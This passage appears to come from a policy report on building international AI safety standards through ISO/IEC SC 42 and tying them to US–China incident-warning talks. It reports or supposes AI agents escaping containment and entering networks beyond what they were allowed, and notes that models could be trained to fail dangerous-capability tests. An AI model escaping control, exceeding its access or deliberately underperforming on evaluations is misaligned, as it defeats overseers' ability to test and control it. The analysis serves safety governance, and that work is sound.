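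1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 40 per cent, if the attempts are independent. With a threshold of 20 per cent, only one of them would have to add safeguards, even though they tested the same model.

A reporting standard could require developers to state the model version, the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and whether its safeguards were on. They would not have to reveal the test questions. American developers would disclose more than Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, because anyone can already download and test those models. But the American companies already release much of this information in the reports they publish with new models. A Chinese developer might worry more about giving its own regulator evidence against it.

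Incident classes rank second partly because SC 42 has already started on them. The remaining difficulty is how to classify near misses. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event that "directly or indirectly causes consequences" such as injury or property loss, so an escape attempt that a firewall stopped would not count. The conference's report also treats sharing near misses as part of being prepared, and finds that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The two definitions could be compatible if SC 42 made near misses a separate class. A list of classes discloses almost no information, although an actual incident report might disclose a great deal.

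A common threshold would do more for safety than a common incident form, but it is hard to agree on. In their 2025 frameworks, both OpenAI and Anthropic asked whether a model could give substantial help with a weapon to someone with only basic technical training. Engineers could probably standardise that question, but they would find it harder to decide how much help is too much, because that depends on how much risk a country will accept. This is why *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* assigned thresholds to a group of like-minded countries. SC 42 could start by standardising how a developer states its threshold and leave the level to the developer or its government.

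Vocabulary is the easiest part to standardize. A draft amendment to SC 42's terminology standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), already defines terms such as "AI model" and "generative AI". Definitions of terms such as "dangerous capability" and "loss of control" would be more useful for work on catastrophic risk. Agreeing on them would prevent some misunderstandings in a crisis, but it wouldn't make developers act on the dangers. It would make sense to write the definitions as part of the reporting and incident standards, where the experts would have to test them against real examples.

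Detailed safeguards are valuable but the least likely to become standards. A standard that described exactly how a filter recognises requests for help with a weapon would also help people get past the filter. Methods for protecting a model's weights from theft are sensitive for the same reason, and each government may suspect the other of trying to steal them. A standard could avoid disclosing methods by specifying a result, such as the share of attacks a filter must withstand, and leaving the method to the developer. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove many of its safeguards, so some Chinese developers could meet such a requirement only by keeping their most capable models closed, which would give them a strong commercial reason to vote against it.

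## Where the standards process limits work on catastrophic risk

Even a text that both countries would accept, such as a common format for evaluation reports, must go through a procedure that ISO and IEC designed for slower-moving subjects. A project often takes more than three years, and every country on the committee sees the drafts. National bodies choose most of the experts, and no company has to follow the finished standard. These features all make work on catastrophic risk harder, though ISO's rules offer partial workarounds for most of them.

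### Development times and model releases

ISO has dropped its 18- and 24-month development tracks, so every project now gets 36 months, according to ISO's *Update project timeframe*. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the enquiry vote six months before its deadline.

SC 42's best-known standards took more than 36 months. The risk management standard, ISO/IEC 23894, took about 44, from June 2019 to February 2023, according to the ISO record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*. The committee draft was ready after a year, and the later stages took the rest. ISO/IEC 42001 took almost 40 months, from 26 August 2020 to 18 December 2023, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. The committee missed the due date given in ISO/IEC (2023) by nearly four months, and the terminology standard was more than four months late.

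Under the current rules, the standard comment and voting periods after a project's approval total 26 weeks, about 15 per cent of the time ISO/IEC 42001 took to develop. Experts spend most of a project writing, meeting and answering comments, so shorter ballots would not save much time.

Frontier developers move much faster than the standards process. In September 2024, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield expected developers to train and evaluate GPT-5, Gemini 2, Claude 4 and Llama 4 in 2024 and 2025, and independent testing of advanced models to begin in earnest with that generation (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Developers had released all four by August 2025, eleven months later, which is under a third of the time ISO allows for one project. They have since released newer generations.

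Many releases are variants of one generation, so not every release needs a new test. A standard's age also matters more for some subjects than for others. ISO/IEC 42001 reached the draft stage on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing did the standard fairly little harm, because its requirement to assess risks applies to chatbots as well as to older software. A list of test questions written that month would have been nearly useless by the time the standard was published.

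A committee can publish sooner if it accepts a less authoritative document. The main options under the 2026 rules are:

| Document | Who must approve the text | Voting period | Maximum life |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of P-members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks, and usually 6 more | None |
| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting | 8 weeks | None |
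| Publicly Available Specification | More than half of P-members voting | 8 weeks | 6 years |
| International Workshop Agreement | The workshop's participants, by consensus | No ballot | 6 years |

A Publicly Available Specification can reproduce a document that an outside organisation has published, and SC 42's chair can put it straight to a vote. The committee could take up a safety institute's reporting template this way within a few months, if the institute agreed. A workshop could be almost as quick. ISO's management board must approve it and the organisers must announce it at least 90 days ahead, but ISO then publishes the participants' text without a ballot.

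These documents can still be slow to produce. The guide to generative AI risks is a Technical Specification, and it was still a committee draft in June 2026, 26 months after China's standards agency circulated the proposal. The lower voting thresholds can also get a document published sooner, but its approval would no longer show that the United States and China agreed. If 40 P-members voted on a Publicly Available Specification, 21 could approve it over the objections of either country.

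Standardizing the test method but not the specific tasks is more promising. A standard could require a laboratory to use a minimum number of tasks, replace some of them every six months, and report how many attempts the model had at each. The tasks could then change as models improve, without a vote in SC 42.

For material that the committee does want to control, ISO and IEC can publish a standard as a database and approve changes to its entries separately. The usual periods for preparing, reviewing and voting on a change add up to about 22 weeks. SC 42 could keep a list of dangerous scenarios this way and add, for example, a new type of cyberattack in about half a year. Amending an ordinary standard can be much slower. SC 42 approved an amendment to its machine learning framework in October 2025, and ISO still listed it at the first preparatory step in June 2026. However, setting up the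 database would require the full procedure, and all members would see every proposed entry.

### What a dangerous-capability test would disclose

Suppose an American developer has a test of whether a model can guide a beginner through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus. ANSI proposes it to SC 42 as an international standard. The developer would have to disclose more at each stage:

| Stage | Who receives the documents | What they would learn |
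|---|---|---|
| Proposal | All members of SC 42 and its liaison organisations | Why the test is needed, and at least an outline of it |
| Working draft | The working group's experts | Types of task, the scoring method and probably some examples |
| Committee draft | All members, who consult experts at home | The full draft, and a written response to every comment |
| Enquiry draft | Every national body in ISO and IEC, and in some countries the public | The revised text and later the members' comments |
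| Final draft | Every national body | The final text |
| Publication | Anyone who buys the standard | Everything in the text |

SC 42 would send the committee draft to 75 countries, so a test that the United States and China were willing to show each other might still be unsafe to circulate. The enquiry draft would reach more people. During the enquiry on ISO/IEC 42001, anyone who opened a free account with the British national body could read the draft and comment until 2 January 2023, according to a post on AI Standards Hub.

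No rule would require the developer to include the test's tasks. But experts from other countries would want to know whether the test can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and the most convincing evidence would be the tasks and some models' results. Once the developer contributed this material, ISO and IEC could copy it and circulate it in their committees while the members worked towards consensus.

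Objecting to a disclosure could make it worse, because a national body that votes against an enquiry draft must give technical reasons, and ISO circulates them to all the other national bodies. A country that thought a paragraph gave attackers too much help would have to object without revealing to the others which details were dangerous. Publication would also spoil the test, because developers could train a model on the tasks or train it to fail them.

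SC 42 could avoid most of this by publishing a standard for choosing tasks, running the model and reporting the result, while each country's testers kept their own set of tasks secret. American testers would also have to keep their tasks out of the committee's discussions for legal reasons, since the US export exemption covers work on standards that the participants intend to publish.

Secret tasks make results harder to compare. Suppose a model can complete 20 per cent of all tasks of a given type, and each laboratory tests it on 100 tasks drawn at random. The standard error of one laboratory's result is

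√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. For the difference between two laboratories' results it is √2 × 4, or about 5.7 points. They could easily differ by 11 points by chance alone, which is enough to put the same model above a threshold in one country and below it in the other. With 400 tasks each, the likely gap falls to between 5 and 6 points. The standard would therefore need to set a minimum number of tasks, which it can do without revealing any of them.

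One country's tasks might also be harder than the other's. The two laboratories could check for this by testing the same open-weight model and comparing their scores. If the American laboratory reported 30 per cent and the Chinese one 10 per cent, they would know that their task sets did not match, but not which set measured danger better. A common reference model would serve some of the same purpose as the metrologists' travelling coils, and neither laboratory would have to reveal a secret to use it.

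### Who sends experts

The public records of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 do not show how many of its experts come from the companies that build the most advanced models. Its business plan gives the total number of experts and the officers' countries, but not the experts' employers. The clearest link to a developer of large models is to China's Alibaba, whose Qing An leads the guide to generative AI risks. Huawei follows SC 42 closely enough to brief other Chinese companies on it.

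Links to American developers are harder to trace. Cihon found in 2019 that leading laboratories concerned about safety were missing from the committees. Some of them have since obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but a company can follow a standard without helping to write it. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind now sends the people who test its models for dangerous capabilities to the committees.

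It is also unclear whether government testers will work through SC 42. NIST belongs to the American committee that follows SC 42 and also houses CAISI, the government's centre for testing advanced models, so CAISI's staff could easily take part. Singapore, which has a safety institute, took its testing proposal to SC 42. China promised in a Communist Party document to set up a safety institute, and Belfield named CAICT, a state research academy, as one of the candidates. But when Belfield described who was working out the technical details of safety tests in 2024, he listed only the safety institutes, NIST and the European standards bodies, not SC 42.

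Standards work is also a poor fit for busy researchers. SC 42 listed "call fatigue" among its challenges in 2025. A national body has to register each of its experts with a working group, and ISO can remove a persistently inactive expert and bar the national body from reappointing them to the group for a year. A company would have to give up a good part of a safety researcher's time for several years to help produce a document that its competitors could also use.

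Liaison status gives outside organisations another way to take part. The OECD used it to propose a project that SC 42 accepted. A single company can't have this status, because liaison organisations must be non-profit and have members or activities in several countries. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, might qualify for the most limited form, which covers one working group. Two-thirds of the P-members voting would have to approve the application, and if the forum applied from the United States, ISO would consult ANSI before the vote.

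The forum's representatives could then help draft a test standard, but they could not lead the project or vote on it. Some Chinese members might hesitate to give American companies a seat in addition to ANSI's, and a similar Chinese association would probably make approval easier. For a quick consultation, a convenor can invite a researcher to up to two meetings without a vote, provided the researcher's national body is told.

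Joint working groups are less useful for work on catastrophic risk because they connect only committees within ISO and IEC, so SC 42 cannot form one with a laboratory or a safety institute. SC 42 has used them to bring in specialists in software testing and functional safety, who know how to write requirements that another engineer can check. For cybersecurity, including the protection of model weights, it relies instead on an "enhanced liaison" with the responsible committee.

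A workshop agreement would probably attract more frontier experts than any of these arrangements, since organisations can register for the workshop themselves. To keep a balance, the organisers can limit each company to, say, two participants. If a single well-prepared workshop were enough, Anthropic and Alibaba could each commit the people who run their tests to a few days of work instead of several years. ISO would then normally give the document to SC 42 to maintain, so the committee would still need people who understood the document.

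### What a certificate changes

ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how a company manages AI "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications" (ISO, 2023). An auditor can confirm that a developer assessed the risk of weapons misuse and that a senior manager signed the assessment, but not that the assessment was right.

Companies began obtaining these certificates too recently for there to be good evidence of their effects. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is a useful comparison because it also requires procedures and sets no limit on emissions. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. They suggested that facilities took costly steps because the certificate had a good reputation with outsiders.

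*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities varied in how thoroughly they carried out ISO 14001, and that the more thorough ones performed better environmentally. A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which facilities those are.

The reliability of an audit also depends on who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and checked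 some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants cut pollution. Companies that seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate generally choose and pay their auditors too. SC 42's standard for those auditors sets competence requirements but does not stop clients from paying them.

The environmental studies could count pollution and legal violations because these are common, but catastrophes would be too rare for AI researchers to do the same. Suppose an uncertified developer had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and certification halved it. Over ten years, 50 uncertified developers would cause an average of 0.5 catastrophes, and 50 certified ones 0.25. The most likely result would be no catastrophes in either group, so researchers would have to judge certification by near misses and test results.

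Governments can make standards binding by writing them into law. Belfield describes a possible "release gate", at which regulators would decide whether a developer could deploy a high-risk model. They would rely on independent tests that use methods from safety institutes and standards bodies. If the results were not good enough, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield also suggests that only developers who accept oversight should be able to accumulate the most advanced chips, which would give developers a strong reason to accept it.

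A release gate would need a standard for testing models. A law that only required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would make that standard's procedures compulsory without limiting how dangerous a model could be. As with WAPI, making a testing standard legally binding would also give companies and governments more reason to fight over its text, especially if a test could keep a leading American or Chinese model off the market. SC 42 might find it easier to agree on a voluntary testing method first and let each government decide when to require it.

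Even without a new law, a hospital group or a defence ministry could refuse to buy access to a model unless the developer supplied a test report in the standard format. This works best where a few large customers matter to the developer, and it doesn't affect models that the developer uses only internally.

Insurers could also demand test results before covering a developer, but they have less reason to worry about the worst cases because their policies cap what they pay. Suppose an accident with a one in 10,000 chance each year would cause $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $100,000. The premium would reflect about 1 per cent of the expected damage, unless the law required much higher cover or the government shared the loss. Insurance is therefore better suited to enforcing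 standards against ordinary failures than against catastrophic ones.

### Whether quiet committees lower the urgency

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk may object to using standards bodies because the low profile that lets engineers from rival countries cooperate could also make the danger look routine. A minister under pressure to act could point to a project in SC 42 and wait three years for the result, and a developer could respond to questions about loss of control with a certificate. In terms of securitization theory, catastrophic risk would return to ordinary political bargaining before anyone had taken the extraordinary measures it might need.

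ISO's confidentiality rules give this objection some support. Only a meeting's leaders may speak publicly about the consensus, as part of an official press event. An expert who watched a company weaken a requirement could criticise the published text but could not name the company. By contrast, a researcher who gives evidence to a legislature can name the company and explain what it did.

However, legislators do not have to wait for SC 42 to finish a standard, because they can pass an interim rule that applies until it is ready. A member that thinks the committee is neglecting a danger can also formally appeal against its inaction on the ground that this harms safety or health.

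Standards can also make a danger harder to ignore. Politicians can easily put off responding to a general warning about advanced AI. They would find it harder to dismiss a report that an American and a Chinese laboratory had both tested a model by the same method and found that it crossed a threshold for weapons misuse. Certificates are more likely to create false comfort, because they give the public a simple sign of approval and very little information about the model. The objection therefore counts more against relying on ISO/IEC 42001 than against developing a common test, provided that governments require developers to publish the results.

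## How standards work connects with US–China government talks

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The talks are high-profile: cabinet officials run them, and the presidents discussed AI at their summits in September and November. The agreement does not mention standards, but officials will need common terms and methods to exchange warnings or compare safety tests, and SC 42 is already writing some of them.

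### What the two governments agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two sides left chip export controls out of the discussion. They were holding a round of trade talks at the time, which China's commerce ministry said included the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

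President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, including a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further meeting in November and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

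The American text calls the forum the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the term does not appear in the Chinese text.

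President Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than any person. Under that definition, a serious error by an ordinary chatbot would be an "AI incident" but not an "SI incident".

On 10 November Bessent described a fuller agenda for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

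Earlier in the autumn, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* had suggested that the two sides discuss standards for classifying and grading AI risks, along with rules for reporting incidents. The post came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The Chinese word for "standard" can also mean a criterion, so the post was not necessarily referring to ISO.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presents the two positions as opposites. Trump also told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into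 what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control only in general terms and does not mention standards.

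It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held its November round. The governments had not announced a separate date by 17 November. A week later, a photo caption in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next round as set for November. Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the round, or met without announcing it. The caption accompanied a commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, which argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

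### How technical work could reach the talks

Officials would first choose a narrow question, such as what an incident warning should contain. Experts would draft definitions, a form or a test method, and explain any disagreement they could not settle. The officials would then adopt, change or drop the draft. This would leave officials to decide how much risk their country should accept and experts to write the testing procedures.

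No formal route connects the dialogue to SC 42, so Washington would have to work through NIST and ANSI, and Beijing through its standards agency. The people leading the talks also don't work closely on standards. Bessent runs the Treasury, while NIST belongs to the Commerce Department. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* names four supporting agencies on the Chinese side of the earlier talks. They include the industry ministry, which guides China's AI standards, but not SAMR, which oversees China's seat in ISO.

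The governments could instead create their own expert group. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group with subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. They list shared definitions as its first function, alongside routine exchanges of information, notification procedures and reviews after an incident. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea.

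Such a group could include people who already work in SC 42. It could borrow a definition from a committee draft within weeks, long before ISO publishes the standard, and report any problems to SC 42. SC 42 could then make the corrected text available to other countries, so that a developer could use the same incident form in the United States, China and, for example, Singapore.

Brookings recommends keeping the official talks to a modest exchange of technical practices, without a negotiated agreement, and excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This would leave room for SC 42, because comparing two testing methods does not produce a common one. Someone would still have to negotiate the wording of a common method, which standards committees do routinely.

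The wording matters for "human control" because SC 42's definition of "controllable" does not require the intervention to come from a person. A weapon that only a second AI system could stop might meet the definition, but it would not meet the commitment Bessent described. Experts could quickly point out this gap, but defence officials would have to decide what should replace the definition, since they know which decisions they are willing to slow down for human approval.

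### What the incident channel needs

By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a shared understanding of how to respond. Without these, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

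Who sets the threshold is also a political question. A Chinese commentary on the September agreement, Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), identifies the main disagreement as who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. Beijing does not want Washington to decide this alone. Yuyuan Tantian's post goes further than the published agreement by calling for deadlines, a list of information to share and some consequence for failing to report.

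Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets onto the internet and enters the network of a Chinese electricity company. This is not far-fetched. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The Chinese company sees an intrusion from American servers and has to work out whether it is an attack. The two governments would need answers to at least six questions:

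| Question | Existing work that could help | What officials would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an incident if nothing breaks? | SC 42's draft ISO/IEC 25870, which includes near misses | Whether to report near misses |
| Is it serious enough? | OECD definitions, which separate hazards, incidents and serious incidents | The threshold for a warning |
| Whose incident is it? | SC 42's terms for developers, providers and users | Whether a country answers for its open-weight models when foreigners run them |
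| Can anyone stop the system? | ISO/IEC TS 8200, on observing a system and taking control of it | How much to reveal about the system |
| What should the warning contain? | The 36 data elements in the SC 42 draft and the OECD's 29 reporting criteria | Which items to leave out for secrecy |
| How soon must it arrive? | Nothing in the SC 42 draft, which leaves timing to others | The deadline, and when the clock starts |

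The SC 42 draft and the OECD definitions differ on events that could plausibly lead to harm, which the OECD calls hazards and the draft counts as incidents. The officials could use either scheme, but if an American official used one and a Chinese official used the other, they might disagree about whether a warning was due.

The governments also need a threshold because there are so many incidents. Wang cites a Stanford count of 362 AI incidents in 2025 and a British institute's count of 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026 alone. If the channel had carried every case in the British count, officials would have received about ten warnings a day. Differences in what each institute includes probably explain the large gap between the counts as much as any change in the technology does.

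A vague threshold would also make each warning harder to interpret. Suppose Chinese officials initially think the intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If it is an attack, the United States sends a false accident warning 30 per cent of the time. If it is an accident, a clear threshold leads the United States to report it 90 per cent of the time. A vague one lowers this to 50 per cent, because American officials cannot agree on whether it qualifies. These numbers are invented. With a clear threshold, the chance that the intrusion is an attack if no warning arrives is

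(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875.

| Threshold | Chance of an attack if a warning arrives | Chance of an attack if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 25 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Vague | 38 per cent | 58 per cent |

A clear threshold for warnings makes a warning more reassuring but also makes silence more alarming. If the developer has not noticed that its agent escaped, the American government has nothing to report, and Chinese officials may conclude that they are under attack. The channel should therefore let either side ask about an event as well as report one. ISO/IEC 25870 could supply the form for both messages.

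In spring 2026, according to a CNN report that Wang retells, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst recognised the mistake and American forces called off a planned boarding. The Pentagon declined to comment. The incident would count as a near miss under SC 42's draft, but the US military would be very unlikely to report it on a civilian form. The planned memorandum between the two militaries is more likely to cover such cases, though its drafters could borrow SC 42's definitions.

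### Other routes

The dialogue and SC 42 are not the only places where American and Chinese work on AI safety might meet:

| Route | Who is present | What it can do that SC 42 cannot |
|---|---|---|
| SI Dialogue | The two governments | Commit governments and exchange urgent warnings |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testers from the United States and its partners, without China | Test advanced models jointly and keep sensitive results private |
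| ITU | Both governments, other members and companies | Obtain governments' formal approval of a text |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and the governments that join it | Make political agreements and organise aid among its members |
| Unofficial dialogues | Scholars, former officials and some business people | Discuss military AI and try out ideas without committing anyone |

The safety institutes have much of the expertise that SC 42 may lack, and their network can work on a dangerous-capability test without circulating it to 75 countries. China is not in the network, so the network cannot produce a US–China method by itself. But other members could follow Singapore and take the less sensitive parts of their methods to SC 42, where Chinese experts can comment on them.

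Both governments belong to the ITU, which is a UN agency and so fits Beijing's preference for the United Nations. At the Geneva talks in 2024, China called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and for a global framework with "standard norms", according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*. Either government can block an ITU text that has policy implications, so the ITU is a poor place to settle alert thresholds. It could, however, help spread an agreed incident form to governments that take little part in SC 42.

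China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered to host it in Shanghai. A year later, at the annual AI conference there, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). Such an organisation could help these countries pay for computing power or train officials, which SC 42 does not do. American membership looks unlikely while Washington wants to counter China's role in international AI governance, so the organisation offers the two countries little direct contact.

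Unofficial dialogues have the most freedom. Brookings (2026) says its dialogue with Tsinghua University survived because of mutual interest rather than trust, and that participants could explore new issues before governments had settled their positions. Some of these dialogues produce agreed texts. At an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy, the delegations agreed that disputes over matters such as the Entity List could be handled through high-level negotiations involving experts, according to NCUSCR (2026), an American non-profit that works on relations with China.

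Chinese experts have also suggested subjects a committee could take up. One expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrower work on safety evaluation, terminology and communication about incidents. Tsinghua CISS proposes organising the official talks around three groups of risks: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. It considers misuse the most promising place to start. These proposals overlap with SC 42's work, but scholars can recommend a definition without persuading dozens of national bodies to accept it.

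### Whether the talks help or harm the quiet channel

SC 42 still has a role alongside the government talks. The leaders have agreed to have guardrails, a dialogue and an incident channel, but have published almost none of the detail officials would need to use them. The dialogue also depends on the wider relationship. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced computing through overseas data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The first AI exchange took place within trade talks, and the current trade arrangement expires on 10 January 2027. SC 42 has no such deadline, and its incident standard would still be useful to companies if the dialogue stopped.

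The talks should make some of the committee's work more useful. A shared incident form has limited value if neither government has promised to send it to the other, and the September agreement gives both a reason to want such a form. But this is not spillover in Ernst Haas's sense. Neither government has cited SC 42's incident project as a reason for the channel, and their announcements suggest that fear of a dangerous misunderstanding did more to create the channel.

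The same attention could make the drafts connected to the talks more political. If ISO/IEC 25870 determined when Washington had to warn Beijing, US security officials would want to approve American comments on it, and Chinese officials would want to approve China's. In terms of the earlier game, *k* would rise, and engineers might lose the freedom to concede points. Beijing could also present the finished text as part of a global governance framework, giving the Trump administration a reason to oppose wording that its own experts had helped write.

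The two governments can reduce this risk by keeping the threshold for using the channel out of the standard. SC 42 could define five levels of severity and give examples of each. Washington and Beijing could then agree privately to use the channel at level four and above, and later lower the threshold to level three without another committee vote. Engineers would still argue about what belongs at each level, but the governments would decide when one must call the other.
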